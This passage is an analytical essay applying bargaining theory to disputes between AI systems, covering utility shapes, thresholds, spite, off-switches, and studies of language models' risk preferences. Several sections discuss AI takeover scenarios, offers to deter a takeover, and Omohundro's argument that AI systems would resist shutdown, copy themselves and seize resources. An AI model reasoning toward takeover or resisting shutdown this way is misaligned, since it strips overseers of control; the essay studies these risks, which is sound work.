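AI systems might pick up the other causes from human writing, but this is conjecture. Language models learn from text in which people call land holy, treat offers of money as insults and praise those who refuse to compromise. A system trained on such text might come to treat some of its own claims the same way, or it might learn to describe these attitudes without sharing them. None of these studies tested an AI system, but researchers could adapt the design of Ginges and colleagues by offering one the same compromise with and without a material benefit. However, its answers might only repeat what people tend to say, and would not show how it would act when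 its own resources were at stake.

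## Which goals would make an AI system refuse every share?

An AI system with no homeland and no followers could still refuse a share of a stock of resources if the share would do little for its goal. An expansive goal, meaning one that more resources always serve better and that no small amount satisfies, need not lead to such a refusal. For example, a system built to compute as many digits of pi as possible would always have a use for more hardware, but half the hardware would also be useful to it, which leaves room for a deal.

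A deal is hard to find when a system values a share much less than the share's size would suggest. The extreme case is an all-or-nothing goal, under which any outcome short of a high threshold or total success has little or no value. A system with such a goal may be harder to share with than the one computing pi, even if it can use fewer resources.

### Four ways to value a share

As before, A and B dispute a stock of size 1, A would win a war with probability 0.6, and the winner would keep 0.9 because fighting destroys the rest. The table shows what happens under four utility functions, and in each row both systems have the same one. Getting the whole stock always has utility 1, and getting none of it has utility 0. These calculations and the later variations on A and B are illustrations, not published results.

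| Utility of a share x | War is worth | Smallest share each would accept | Splits both prefer to war |
|---|---|---|---|
| x (risk-neutral) | A 0.54, B 0.36 | A 0.54, B 0.36 | A gets 0.54 to 0.64 |
| √x (risk-averse) | A 0.569, B 0.379 | A 0.324, B 0.144 | A gets 0.324 to 0.856 |
| x² (risk-seeking) | A 0.486, B 0.324 | A 0.697, B 0.569 | None |
| 1 if x is at least 0.8, otherwise 0 (threshold) | A 0.6, B 0.4 | A 0.8, B 0.8 | None |

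The smallest acceptable share gives a system as much utility as war, except in the last row, where it is the threshold. In the risk-averse row, for example, war is worth 0.6 × √0.9 = 0.569 to A, and a guaranteed share of 0.324 is worth the same because √0.324 = 0.569.

A random draw with the same odds as war is worth 0.6 to A and 0.4 to B in every row, since the winner gets the whole stock undamaged. The draw is better than war for both systems in every row except the last, where the two are equally good.

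Risk-averse systems can do even better by dividing the stock. If A takes 0.6 of it and B takes 0.4, their utilities are 0.775 and 0.632, well above what the draw offers. Salamon makes the same comparison between humans and an AI in *Risk-averse preferences as an AGI safety technique*, a talk on joint work with Carl Shulman. The two sides could flip a coin for the universe, but if both are risk-averse, they would rather split it evenly for sure. For the risk-seeking systems, the same 0.6 to 0.4 division would be worth only 0.36 and 0.16, so both would rather draw lots.

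### Why appetite alone does not prevent a split

Two systems whose utility is proportional to their resources always have a split that both prefer to war, as long as fighting destroys anything at all. This is true even though each system values the last unit of the stock as much as the first, and so never has nearly enough.

How strongly an AI wants more resources affects how large a share it must be offered to keep the peace. *Risk-Averse AIs* (Thornley and MacAskill, 2026) considers an AI that is risk-neutral about resources and has a 50% chance of taking over the universe. People would have to offer it more than half of the universe to keep it from trying. The paper gives three problems with such an offer: the share would be enormous, the AI could use it to seize the rest, and the AI might not believe that anyone would give up so much. These are serious obstacles to making the offer or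 having it believed, but there is still a share that the AI would accept.

The range is also narrow if war does little damage. If fighting destroyed only 1% of the stock, two risk-neutral systems would have to agree on a share for A between 0.594 and 0.604. The range for the risk-averse systems would hardly shrink.

How sharply utility levels off can matter more than whether a system always wants more. In Thornley and MacAskill's main example, an AI with w dollars has utility 1 − e<sup>−0.01w</sup>, which rises with every extra dollar but never reaches 1. Suppose the AI has a 50% chance of a successful takeover and believes there is a 51% chance that people would keep a promise to pay it. An offer of about $394 is enough to make it cooperate, however much it could gain by taking over, because that amount already brings its utility to about 0.98. With a square-root utility function, which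 also levels off but has no upper limit, A would demand 0.324 of the stock however large the stock was.

Salamon gives an example in which an AI's willingness to gamble depends on a single number in its goal. The AI values copies of some genome, up to a maximum of n. If n is small, the AI prefers a guaranteed trillionth of the universe to a 10% chance of all of it, because a trillionth has room for n copies. If n is as many copies as the universe could hold, the AI takes the 10% chance. If n is vastly larger than that, the AI might stake everything on a tiny chance that unknown physics would give it access to far more resources. Salamon suspects that even this AI might be fairly cautious about ordinary resources, because doubling them would not double its ability to run physics experiments.

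### Systems that would rather gamble

The risk-seeking systems in the table would each accept some shares, but the smallest shares they would accept add up to more than the whole stock. Whether such systems can agree to divide it depends on how strongly they favour risk, how much damage war does and what the other side is like.

If utility is x<sup>1.1</sup> instead of x², A and B are both slightly risk-seeking, but any split that gives A between about 0.566 and 0.609 of the stock is still better for both than war. Such splits exist until the exponent reaches about 1.18. With x², they exist if war would destroy more than about 29% of the stock.

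One cautious party can also be enough to make a split possible. If A's utility is x² and B's is √x, both prefer any share for A between 0.697 and 0.856 to war. B would have to give up most of the stock, but it would rather do that than risk getting nothing. If B is risk-neutral, it won't let A have more than 0.64, which is below A's minimum of 0.697, so no split is possible.

Yass (2024), in *All About Concave and Convex Agents*, describes a much more extreme case, a system whose utility doubles with each extra unit of resources. In the story, the system has taken over the whole world except for the house of one person, who can destroy everything with a bomb if attacked. The system's best plan for seizing the house has a one in eighty billion chance of working. It attacks anyway, because the small extra space would multiply its utility by far more than eighty billion. The attack fails and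 everything is destroyed.

Even this system would prefer a lottery to an attack. A reader commenting on Yass's essay suggests that the person offer it a random draw with a slightly better chance of winning the house, if it agrees to shut down and give back the world if it loses. Another reader proposes that two such systems toss a coin weighted by their relative power, with the loser handing over everything. But the first deal faces the commitment problem that Powell identified. As a reply to that suggestion points out, the deal fails if either side wouldn't keep its word or couldn't prove that it would.

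Strong risk-seeking makes more draws acceptable. If utility were x<sup>10</sup>, war would be worth only 0.21 to A and 0.14 to B, and both would prefer a draw to war if it gave A a chance of winning between 0.21 and 0.86. Such systems have little reason to divide the stock but much to gain from settling without damage.

### When war costs the winner nothing

The lottery argument fails in the threshold row because it depends on how much fighting sets each side back in terms of its own goal. Fearon measures the loss from war relative to what a side could gain by winning, so the same physical damage can be a large loss in a dispute over something trivial and a small one in a dispute over something vital. For two systems that each need 0.8 of the stock, the loss is exactly zero, because the winner still has more than it needs after war destroys a tenth of the stock. If A then rates its own chance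 of winning even slightly higher than B rates A's chance, no lottery is acceptable to both.

None of this gives A and B a reason to prefer war, and small changes can restore a reason to prefer peace. Suppose a war had a one in ten chance of destroying more than a fifth of the stock, which would leave the winner with less than 0.8. War would then be worth 0.54 to A and 0.36 to B, as it is for risk-neutral systems. Real wars have uncertain costs, so an exact tie between war and peace is unlikely unless the winner would be left with far more than it needed.

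Caring a little about resources beyond the threshold also breaks the tie, but only slightly. If reaching 0.8 accounts for 99% of each system's utility and the rest is proportional to its share, both systems prefer a draw to war only if the draw gives A a chance of winning between 0.5994 and 0.6004. This range is so narrow that a small disagreement about the odds would still rule out a deal.

The tie also depends on both systems having such a goal. Suppose A needs 0.8 of the stock and B is risk-neutral. A has no use for the remaining 0.2, so B can keep it whatever the result, and they can draw lots for the other 0.8. If A's chance in the draw is 0.7, the draw is worth 0.7 to A, compared with 0.6 from war. B gets 0.2 if it loses and the whole stock if it wins, an average of 0.44, compared with 0.36 from war. Any chance for A between 0.6 and 0.8 leaves both better off than war. B gains because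 it values the 0.2 that A doesn't need. If B also needed 0.8 of the stock, the 0.2 alone would be worthless to both systems.

### What happens at other thresholds

An all-or-nothing goal doesn't always rule out a split. If A and B each need only 0.4 of the stock, any division that gives A between 0.4 and 0.6 satisfies both completely. Both would prefer such a division to war even if war did no damage, because A would otherwise have only a 60% chance of success and B a 40% chance. Two systems with different thresholds can also share the stock if their thresholds add up to no more than 1.

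If both systems need exactly half the stock, only an even split works, and if both need any more than half, no split does. Needing half is a stricter condition than having no use for more than half. Suppose each system's utility rises steadily until it has half the stock and then stops rising. A would then accept any share above 0.3 and B any share above 0.2, because each gets some value from partial success. Division fails only for systems that get nothing from a share below the threshold.

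When both thresholds are very high, such as 0.95, war is worth nothing to either system because it destroys so much of the stock that even the winner fails. Any random draw that gives both some chance of winning is better. The result of the draw is also easier to enforce, because the loser can't achieve its goal by attacking and has no reason to attack unless it also wants its rival to fail. But if the loser later found a way to seize the stock while destroying less than 5% of it, it would have a reason to attack.

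The worst thresholds are therefore those above half the stock but no higher than what a victor would keep, which in the running example means between 0.5 and 0.9. A more destructive war would narrow this interval. If fighting destroyed 40% of the stock, only thresholds between 0.5 and 0.6 would leave both systems with nothing to gain from peace, and if it destroyed half or more, no threshold would. More precise weapons would widen the interval, because they would destroy less of the stock and so leave the winner enough to meet a higher threshold.

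### What the share is a share of

All of these results depend on the unit we use to measure the stock. O'Neill (1998), in *Risk Aversion in International Relations Theory*, shows that a person facing a single decision can be risk-seeking on one measure and risk-averse on another. He imagines someone who invests $10,000 for ten years and whose utility is i<sup>3/2</sup>, where i is the annual interest rate. This investor is risk-seeking about the interest rate and would prefer an even chance of 10% or 20% to a certain 15%. Those rates produce final sums of about $25,900 and $61,900. But the investor would prefer a certain sum of about $43,900, the average of the two, to the same gamble, and so is risk-averse about money at these rates.

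O'Neill mainly objects that many decisions in international politics have no suitable measure. Forming an alliance or signing a treaty doesn't come in equal steps, so calling a leader risk-seeking about it has no clear meaning. The same objection would apply to A and B if they were disputing a mixture of hardware, land and legal rights. We could still ask which settlements each prefers to war, but calling them risk-seeking wouldn't show that no division would work.

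An AI system's attitude to risk about resources often depends on how resources convert into whatever its goal is about. Thornley and MacAskill give the example of an AI that values only paperclips and is risk-neutral about their number. If each extra unit of resources makes one extra paperclip, it is also risk-neutral about resources. But if it uses the richest ore first and each further tonne takes more resources to extract, it will be risk-averse about resources, even though it values the last paperclip as much as the first. If large factories are more efficient than small ones, it may be risk-seeking about resources.

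Two systems that can't divide a resource may still be able to divide what it produces or the time for which they use it. Suppose A and B each value output in proportion to its amount, but doubling the hardware quadruples the output. They are then risk-seeking about hardware, as in the table, and no split of the hardware is acceptable to both. But A could run all the hardware for 60% of the time and B for the other 40%. A would then produce 0.6 of the maximum output for certain, compared with an expected 0.486 from war, and B would produce 0.4 for certain, compared with an expected 0.324.

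Taking turns can work even for a threshold goal. If A needs 0.8 of a computing cluster for a month-long calculation, it can hand the cluster over when it finishes, and both systems can succeed. Taking turns doesn't help if A needs that share permanently. Even when it could work, the system that goes second has to trust the first to give up the hardware on time, and holding the hardware may put the first in a better position to win a war.

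## What might AI systems fight over that comes only whole?

Two AI systems could divide most of what they need, including matter, energy and computing power, in almost any proportion. A and B could divide a data centre with thousands of processors far more finely than they would need to reach a split that both prefer to war. If AI systems ever fight over something that comes only whole, it will probably be a position or a power rather than a material.

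The most likely candidates are final control over the future, the values of a single successor system, an off-switch, a right to self-improvement, and a rival's continued existence. The parties could share some of these, although each appears to be something only one party can have, like a throne. Others are dangerous mainly because of what the holder could do next.

### Control and succession

A system has final control over the future if it decides what happens and no one can overrule it. Two systems can't both have final control over the same thing, but they could each have it over different things, such as separate groups of galaxies.

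In *Gains from Trade through Compromise*, Tomasik imagines two movements racing to control the first artificial general intelligence. The winner could then impose its values on everything within reach. Galaxies can be shared, but the race is winner-takes-all because the winner could seize all of them. If neither side could use its share to take the rest, they could divide control as they would divide land.

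The values of a successor system seem more like a throne, which can't be divided. Suppose A and B have to hand their affairs to a single, more capable system, which will act on one set of goals. Unlike a prince, this successor can be designed with goals that serve both sides. Clifton and colleagues suggest that AI systems might build such a successor to carry out a treaty. Having only one successor therefore doesn't in itself prevent a compromise, although a blended goal may be worth nothing to a system with a high threshold for success.

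### Off-switches and self-improvement

Goldstein expects powerful AI systems to resist an off-switch, because a system that someone can turn off may be unable to pursue its goal. He is writing about humans and AI systems, but one AI system could demand an off-switch over another for the same reason that humans might. The switch either works or doesn't, so there seems to be no middle ground.

In practice, A and B could vary what the switch turns off, who has to consent and how much warning A gets. For example, they could agree on a switch that stops only A's weapons, or one that works only if a neutral third system agrees. Tomasik describes a similar compromise over a robotics company's training method, which is very effective but makes the robots suffer. Campaigners want a ban, and the two sides eventually agree that the company may use the method only when it shows an ethics committee a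 clear need.

The harder problem is that B could break its promise after A accepts the switch. If the switch would certainly stop A in a war, A's chance of winning falls from 0.6 to zero, and B can then demand the whole stock. A won't accept the switch for less than the 0.54 it expects from fighting now, but B could promise that much and take it back once it had the switch. A weaker switch would shift power by less, so the parties can choose the size of the concession. Goldstein calls this a bargain over a power shift, like a dispute over a right to self-improvement.

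Two AI systems in a dispute over self-improvement could improve in step, so that A's chance of winning a war stayed at 0.6 however capable both became. Humans facing an AI system may not have this option. For it to work, each system would have to be able to check the other's progress, and improvements would have to come gradually. But Goldstein points to evidence that new capabilities can appear suddenly as developers use more data and computing power. If A made such a leap first, it might be able to win before B caught up.

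### When a small concession changes the odds

A concession that makes a rival stronger may let it demand more later, which might seem a reason never to make one. Fearon (1996), in *Bargaining Over Objects that Influence Future Bargaining Power*, examined this problem with a model in which two states bargain repeatedly over territory. In each round, one state proposes a division and the other accepts it or fights. The proposer's chance of winning a fight depends on how much territory it held after the previous round.

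Powell reports that the two sides in this model never fight if small changes in territory always cause small changes in the odds of winning a war. Each time, the proposer demands just enough to leave the other side indifferent between giving way and fighting. The other side may lose land round after round, but no single demand gives it a reason to go to war.

War becomes possible if the odds of winning jump at some point, as they might when a border crosses a mountain pass. How big the jump must be depends on who makes the offers. Suppose the stake is worth 1 now but only 0.9 after a war, and B demands some hardware that would reduce A's chance of winning from 0.6 to 0.5. Once B has the hardware, war would be worth 0.45 to it. If A makes the offers, it can give B 0.45 and keep 0.55, slightly more than the 0.54 it could expect from fighting now, so A concedes. But if the hardware would reduce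 A's chance to 0.45, A would have to give B 0.495 to avoid a war later and would keep only 0.505, so A fights now.

In Powell's version of the model, a sufficiently patient A fights first if its chance of winning is about to drop by more than d/(1 − d), where d is the fraction that war destroys. In the running example, this threshold is about 0.11. If B makes the offers instead, it will leave A with only what A could get by fighting at the new, worse odds, so any sudden drop is enough to make a sufficiently patient A fight first.

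These jumps can make a divisible stock behave as if it were whole. Suppose whichever system holds more than half of the hardware is certain to win any later war. Every split in the original bargaining range gives A between 0.54 and 0.64, and A could use that majority to take the rest, so B does better by fighting now, which gives it an expected 0.36. An even split would protect B but would give A less than it expects from war. No division is acceptable to both, even though the hardware consists of thousands of separate processors. Putting some of it under joint control might help if that kept either side from gaining a decisive majority.

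Powell considers a jump of d/(1 − d) or more fairly implausible when states bargain over territory. Such a jump may be more plausible for AI systems, which could fight with the same hardware they were fighting over. But the evidence is thin, because the sudden improvements Goldstein cites were in benchmark scores, and he says there is no obvious way to convert those into a chance of victory.

### The cost of guarding a division

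Even if the odds never change, A and B may have to maintain defences indefinitely to deter each other from attacking. Suppose each must spend 6% of the stock's total output on defence for ever, and a war would permanently cut that output by 10%. Peace would leave them 0.88 of the original output to divide, while war would leave the winner 0.90 and no rival to defend against. A still wants at least 0.54 and B at least 0.36. These add up to 0.90, more than the 0.88 available, so no division satisfies both.

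Powell shows that if the sides are patient enough, at least one of them prefers war whenever the defence needed to keep the peace costs more than war would destroy. Patience matters because the damage begins at once, while the savings on defence build up over time. In a 1953 letter to his Secretary of State, President Eisenhower thought the United States could deter a Soviet nuclear attack, but worried that the cost of doing so indefinitely would drive the country to war or to some form of dictatorship.

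Coe (2012), in *Economic Origins of War and Peace*, calls this situation costly peace and argues that the cost of arming explains the Iraq War of 2003. He also describes a related model by Slantchev, in which a state borrows to arm itself and the burden of repaying the debt in peacetime can lead to war. Coe and Dalton (2023), in *Arming Costs Humanity More Than War*, reach the conclusion in their title by comparing military budgets with estimates of what wars have cost. But their comparison is for humanity as a whole, so it doesn't show that any particular pair of rivals would save money by fighting.

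A more destructive war can make peace easier to reach, but when peace itself uses up resources, the two sides can still end up with less. If war destroyed 15% of production instead of 10%, A and B could find a division that both preferred to fighting, but they would have 0.88 between them, less than the 0.90 that would have survived the less destructive war.

Guarding a border, like breaking up a computing cluster, uses up value that a deal would save. But A and B would not need to guard the border if they could trust each other to disarm. Coe traces costly peace to the same problems of commitment and information that cause other wars. The Center on Long-Term Risk's *Commitment ability in multipolar AI scenarios* warns that AI systems without enforceable commitments would keep losing resources to arms races, in addition to the direct losses from conflict.

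### When one goal forbids what the other produces

A border doesn't settle a dispute if one side cares what happens beyond it. The movements in Tomasik's race have this problem. The deep ecologists want to preserve wild ecosystems, including the suffering in them. The animal welfarists want to reduce that suffering, even if most wild habitats disappear. Each side values complete victory at 100 and defeat at 0. They are equally strong, so a fight is worth 50 to each.

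Tomasik proposes a compromise in which the welfarists remove 60% of the suffering animals, choosing those that matter least to the ecologists, such as insects that larger animals don't depend on. They keep some of every species, and add robot animals and simulations that don't suffer. He supposes that the ecologists would value this at 60. The welfarists also get 60, so both sides do better than they would by fighting, even if the fight did no damage.

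The numbers are invented, but the gain comes from a difference in what the two sides value. The ecologists care most about diversity and large animals, while the welfarists care about how many animals suffer, so each can give up what it values least. If the ecologists valued every insect as much as every elephant, removing 60% of the animals would leave them with a value of 40. The two sides' values would then add up to 100 under any compromise, and the only gain from a deal would be avoiding the damage of war.

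A prohibition is much harder to bargain over if a single violation is as bad as a million. Suppose B has the all-or-nothing goal that no animal suffer anywhere. Reducing the number of suffering animals by 99% is then worth nothing to B, so no compromise on the number can help.

A dispute over a rival's continued existence may be easier to settle than it sounds. If system B objects only to what system A produces, they can bargain over how much A produces. If B fears what A could do later, the dispute is about power. Even if B demands that A shut down, the two may be able to reach a deal, because a system may want to survive only so that it can pursue its goal. If A wants to calculate digits of pi, it loses nothing by shutting down as long as B continues the calculation equally well. But A would have to trust B completely, because once shut down it could do nothing if B stopped.

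### Goals that require a rival to lose

Some goals make a system want its rival to do badly. The Center on Long-Term Risk's *Making AIs less likely to be spiteful* (2023) defines spite as wanting, at least under some conditions, to frustrate another agent's preferences for its own sake. A spiteful system minds the destruction of resources less because its rival loses them too, and values victory more because the rival ends up with less.

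Suppose B is spiteful and values any outcome at its own share minus A's. War is then worth 0.36 − 0.54 = −0.18 to B, so B will accept any split that gives A less than 0.59. A still accepts anything above 0.54. The two can therefore still reach a deal, though the bargaining range is half as wide as it would be without B's spite.

If A has the same attitude, war is worth 0.18 to A, and A won't take less than 0.59. The only split both would accept gives A exactly 0.59, and neither gains anything by choosing it over war. Drawing lots doesn't help, because only a draw that gave A a 0.59 chance would be as good as war for both. If each cared more about the other's losses than about its own gains, any split of the stock or draw for it would leave at least one of them preferring war. The only deals that would improve on war for both would destroy more of the stock than war does.

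A system might instead want only to rank first. First place really is indivisible, since only one system can hold it. War gives A a 0.6 chance of first place and B a 0.4 chance. If both care only about ranking first, a lottery with the same odds is no better for either than war, because neither minds the damage war causes. They might take turns if they valued time spent in first place, but not if only the final ranking mattered.

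Clifton and colleagues describe two extreme cases in which an agent may lose nothing, by its own standards, from conflict. A purely spiteful agent acts as if its goal were to minimise another agent's utility, so any deal that helps one side hurts the other. An unforgiving agent would rather punish its rival indefinitely than accept any settlement but the one it prefers. They consider both extremes unlikely, but warn that milder versions would still narrow the bargaining range. A small disagreement about the odds, or a promise that neither side could enforce, would then be more likely to lead A and B to fight.

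### What side payments can settle

Side payments work best when the parties value things differently. Suppose A and B dispute a computing cluster and a data archive, neither of which they can divide. A values the cluster at 0.8 of the total and the archive at 0.2, while B's values are reversed. If A takes the cluster and B takes the archive, each gets 0.8, whereas fighting for both would give A 0.54 and B 0.36. But if both value the cluster at 0.8, whichever gets the archive has only 0.2 and would rather fight.

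Redwood Research's *The case for satiating cheaply-satisfied AI preferences* argues that developers should consider satisfying an AI system's unintended preferences when doing so takes few resources and is safe enough, because refusing can needlessly make a cooperative situation adversarial. A could likewise give B something that B wants and A hardly needs, in exchange for B's agreement on something important to A. This would work even if B wanted to rank first, as long as B wanted something else enough to give up its claim to first place.

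Payments are less useful when the dispute is over power, because the side that gains power can take the payment back. A might let B hold an off-switch over it in exchange for work B had already completed, such as a long calculation, if the result was all A wanted. But A couldn't safely accept payment in hardware that it needed to keep. Final control and the right to self-improvement raise the same problem, but in each case A and B could agree on terms if they had a way to enforce them.

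Few of the things AI systems might fight over would still be indivisible if the systems could make binding promises. One is first place, if the systems want nothing else, and another is a total ban on something that a rival's goal requires. Both are indivisible because of what the systems want, so whether they could cause a war depends on what goals AI systems have.

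## Are AI systems likely to have goals of this kind?

Capable AI systems will probably want more resources than they have. But a system would refuse every share only if it had a more unusual goal, such as ranking first or reaching a threshold above half of whatever is in dispute. There are few reasons to expect such goals by default, though some kinds of training might produce them. Experiments on current language models have found little sign of them, but most of these experiments used small, hypothetical choices, which are weak evidence about what a system would do when much of the world is at stake.

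### Why most goals favour more resources

*The Basic AI Drives* (Omohundro, 2008) argues that sufficiently advanced AI systems of any design will, among other tendencies, tend to acquire resources unless something explicitly counteracts this. Omohundro's *AGI-08 Talk* (2009), a short version of the argument, gives the example of a robot built to play chess. The robot would resist being switched off, because it can't play chess while off. It would also break into other machines to copy itself, and it would steal resources. More space, time, energy and matter help with almost any goal, and the robot has no built-in reason to care whom it hurts in getting them.

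This argument explains why resources are useful, but not how much a system gains from more resources once it has plenty, or whether force is the best way to get them. Shulman (2010), in *Omohundro's "basic AI drives" and catastrophic risks*, replied that an AI system's readiness to attack depends on how the value of cooperating compares with the values of victory and defeat. If defeat has utility 0, victory has utility 1 and cooperation has utility c, the system attacks only if its chance of winning is above c. A system with a 20% chance of defeating humanity would therefore cooperate if cooperation had a utility above 0.2.

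For this reason, Shulman finds Omohundro's drives less threatening in systems that might defeat humanity but can't be confident of succeeding. He suggests that developers who can't make AI systems reliably safe could still reduce the risk by building systems whose demands are easy to satisfy. A small reward would bring c close to 1 for such a system, if the system expected to receive it. Salamon points out that people might break their promise, and that no deal is possible once the system thinks it is more likely to escape than to be rewarded.

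### Do most goals have diminishing returns?

Salamon also mentions an argument that most AI systems people could design would value each extra unit of resources less than the last. She agrees that Omohundro's drive for resources is general, but thinks it is weaker than one might expect. Her example of a system that values copies of a genome, up to some maximum, suggests why. The system would value resources in proportion to their amount, up to the whole universe, only if the maximum were about the number of copies the universe could hold. That would be a coincidence, since the maximum could be almost any number.

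But some simple goals have no maximum. A system whose goal is to make as many paperclips as possible might make as many from the billionth galaxy as from the first, so its returns need not diminish even at cosmic scale. Training could produce such a goal by never giving the system a reason to stop. In *Risk-Averse AIs*, Thornley and MacAskill consider a paperclip goal with steeply diminishing returns that is only slightly more complex than one without them, so we can't tell from simplicity alone which kind of goal a system is likely to have.

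A system wouldn't necessarily reason its way out of being risk-averse, because risk aversion needn't involve inconsistent preferences. Omohundro expects self-improving systems to remove such inconsistencies because rivals could exploit them. A system that preferred Memphis to New York, New York to Chicago and Chicago to Memphis, for example, would waste energy travelling in circles. Thornley and MacAskill note that a system with the risk-averse utility function they recommend obeys the standard axioms of expected utility. It also rejects a series of independent gambles if it would reject each one alone, whereas the prospect of many repetitions can make systems with some other kinds of risk aversion more willing to gamble.

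Even a risk-neutral system will accept some share if war does damage, so a system that refuses every share is more likely to have a high threshold. Many tasks people give AI systems have thresholds (a program either passes its tests or doesn't), but most of these tasks need very few resources. In the running example, thresholds leave both systems with nothing to gain from peace only if each system needs between 0.5 and 0.9 of the stock. If a system's threshold could lie anywhere from a billionth of the stock to a billion times the stock, with every order of magnitude equally likely, it would fall in that interval about one time in 70, and both systems' thresholds would have to fall there.

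This estimate doesn't apply to goals that cover everything there is, such as preventing every instance of some harm. Thornley and MacAskill consider a similar case, an AI system that is desperate to avoid a catastrophe. A takeover could prevent the catastrophe, while payment for cooperating could only make it less bad. The system still cooperates if it thinks it is slightly more likely to be paid than to succeed in a takeover, because it cares almost as much about reducing the harm as about preventing it. But a system that cared only about preventing the harm entirely would see no value in reducing it, so payment would not persuade it to cooperate.

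Many unintended goals may be much easier to satisfy. Redwood Research suggests that a system might mainly want a high score from whatever grades its work, which its developer could simply provide. But if most of a system's motives were of this kind and the rest were ambitious, meeting the easily satisfied ones could leave the ambitious ones to determine its behavior. It is also hard to find out what a system wants. When Redwood Research tried to elicit preferences from Claude Opus 4.6 in two trials, the model generally denied having any. In one trial it reluctantly chose a donation to the charity GiveDirectly, and in the other it refused to choose.

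### How training could reward a rival's loss

A system could come to want its rivals to lose because of how developers choose which systems to keep. Suppose they train two systems in the same environment and keep the one with the higher score. One has 10 points and the other has 12, but the first can give up 1 point to lower the other's score by 4, and so win 9 to 8. If the developers had rewarded each system for its own score, the same move would have reduced its reward. The Center on Long-Term Risk warns that competitive training of this kind could produce a system that values harming its rivals as an end in itself.

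Such a system could also learn spite from people. A model trained to imitate someone who retaliates even when it harms them might acquire revenge as a goal. Human negotiators tend to overestimate how far one side's gain must be the other's loss, so a system that learns from them might treat a dispute as a contest even when both sides could gain.

Training may also fail to correct excessive punishments. Two systems might learn to keep a deal because each would punish any breach forever. If neither breaks the deal during training, the punishment never happens, so nothing in training discourages it. The systems could then be deployed without anyone having observed that they are ready to punish this way.

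A vengeful goal can be useful to the system that has it, because rivals who know about the goal will be more careful not to provoke that system. The Center on Long-Term Risk thinks training could select for spite for this reason. Omohundro credits Shulman with a related idea, in which a system rewrites its utility function to value retribution and then shows its rivals the change. This would be an exception to Omohundro's rule that AI systems will try to keep their goals unchanged.

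All of this is conjecture about how training works. The Center on Long-Term Risk says it is very unclear how an AI system's final goals would depend on its training environment if attempts to align it failed. It still proposes precautions that would take few resources, such as replacing zero-sum games with tasks that teach the same skills, and selecting systems by absolute performance. Both would also make a system less likely to learn to care about ranking first.

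### Could such systems get what they want by trading?

An AI system whose goals had nothing in common with human ones might still do better by working than by fighting. If the law let it own property, a system that wanted paperclips could earn wages and buy them. An attempt to take over might fail, and each ally it recruited would make discovery more likely. Highly skilled systems could earn high wages, so they would have less need to steal. They would also have a reason to defend property rights, since newer systems will one day make them obsolete and, without those rights, might seize what they own.

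One objection is that a system far more capable than humans would gain little by trading with them and could take what it wanted at little risk. This objection is weaker for A and B because they are closely matched. But the argument also depends on a legal order strong enough to protect what each side earns, which A and B may not have.

The argument also assumes that AI systems value partial success. Wages buy a share of the world's resources, so they appeal to a system that can use a share. A system that needs 80% of those resources would settle for wages only if it expected to earn that much eventually, and one that wanted to rank first would compare its earnings with its rival's. Trade therefore makes war less attractive mainly to systems that would have agreed to divide the resources anyway.

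### Do current models have consistent preferences?

Asking whether a system is risk-seeking or has a threshold makes sense only if its choices roughly fit some utility function. Mazeika, Yin and colleagues (2025) tested this in *Utility Engineering* on 23 language models, using 500 outcomes that ranged from receiving a pet parrot to AI systems gaining the right to own property. They asked each model to choose between pairs of outcomes, swapped the order to reduce bias towards whichever came first, and fitted a utility function to the answers. The largest models had circular preferences (preferring A to B, B to C and C to A) in fewer than 1% of sampled triples. Larger models also came closer to valuing a gamble at the average utility of its outcomes, as an expected-utility maximiser would.

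The utilities found by Mazeika and colleagues give some reason to expect compromise. When they varied the quantity of a good, such as the number of lives saved, utility often rose with the logarithm of the quantity, so each doubling added the same amount of utility. If a model judged gambles by this curve, it would be indifferent between 100 units for certain and an even chance of 10 or 1,000. Larger models also tended to rank outcomes lower if those outcomes gave an AI coercive power, though some capable models did not.

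These rankings may have little effect on what models do. In *When Preferences Fail to Become Incentives*, Zhou and Ackerman (2026) fitted utilities to the choices of seven newer models and predicted 94% of held-out choices. They then asked the models to write essays, grant abstracts, incident reports and translations for a competition in which a sponsor would fund a particular outcome if the model's entry won. A panel of language models judged the entries without knowing which outcome was at stake. Excluding ties, the entry written for the outcome the model ranked higher won 51.2% of the time, which is indistinguishable from chance. The models had been capable of better work, since the entries they wrote when simply urged to try hard won 76.8% of the time.

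A model could therefore rank outcomes consistently without trying to bring about the ones it prefers. Its stated preferences would then be a poor guide to whether it would fight for them. But the models may not have taken the sponsor's promise seriously, and the experiment did not test systems that act over long periods with real resources.

Models are less consistent when they put numbers on someone else's preferences. In *LLM-Derived Preference Judgments Are Not Self-Consistent*, Ford, Bahk and colleagues (2026) asked six models for numerical judgements about a person's preferences among flights, apartments and hotels, such as how much the person would pay. The judgements contained large inconsistencies that no single utility function could reproduce. An AI system negotiating on someone's behalf might make similar errors and reject a share that the person would gladly have taken.

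### How current models choose between gambles

The most direct evidence on attitudes to risk comes from Mikaelson, Adragna and colleagues (2026), in *Benchmarking AI Risk Behaviors*. In one experiment, they offered models a choice between a sure amount of 5 to 15 tokens and an even chance of 20 tokens or nothing, then estimated the sure amount each model considered as good as the gamble. That amount was 7.57 tokens for OpenAI's GPT-4.1, 9.29 for GPT-5.1 and 9.49 for GPT-5.6, which they count as perfectly risk-neutral.

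The researchers found that many of the newest models simply calculate expected values, largely regardless of what the gamble is about. Anthropic's Claude Opus 5 was more risk-averse, and its answers depended more on what the gamble was about and how the researchers asked the question. Its estimate shifted by about 1.5 tokens depending on whether it saw the sure amounts all at once or one at a time, while GPT-5.6's did not change. Opus 5.5 was even more cautious and very often refused to choose.

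Neither attitude would make a system refuse every share, but a gamble over 20 tokens is very different from a gamble over the future. Thornley and MacAskill describe a system that looks risk-neutral because it is almost indifferent between $1,000 and a 50% chance of $2,001. But its utility levels off so much at higher amounts that it would prefer a 51% chance of about $4 million to a 50% chance of any sum, however large. A system could also be risk-neutral about tokens and have a threshold that mattered only when it was competing for most of the world's computing power. Mikaelson and colleagues also used only even odds, and warn that a model's answers about lotteries may not predict how it would act as an agent.

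A model that isn't especially averse to risk may also turn down a gamble because it overestimates the danger. *Some Large Language Models Exhibit Consistent Risk Attitudes* (2026) separates risk aversion from misjudged risk by measuring how a model's decisions change with the level of risk it perceives.

Developers may be able to choose a system's attitude to risk. In *Character Training for Risk-Averse Agents*, Dhoot, Pandey and colleagues (2026) wrote descriptions of a risk-averse character and trained four Qwen and Gemma models, with 9 to 31 billion parameters, to behave like that character. One test question gives the model $70,000 and a choice between two gambles, either of which could lose it all the money. The first offers an 86% chance of gaining $28,000, and the second a 78% chance of gaining $890,000. A risk-neutral system would take the second, but the training aims to make the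 model take the first.

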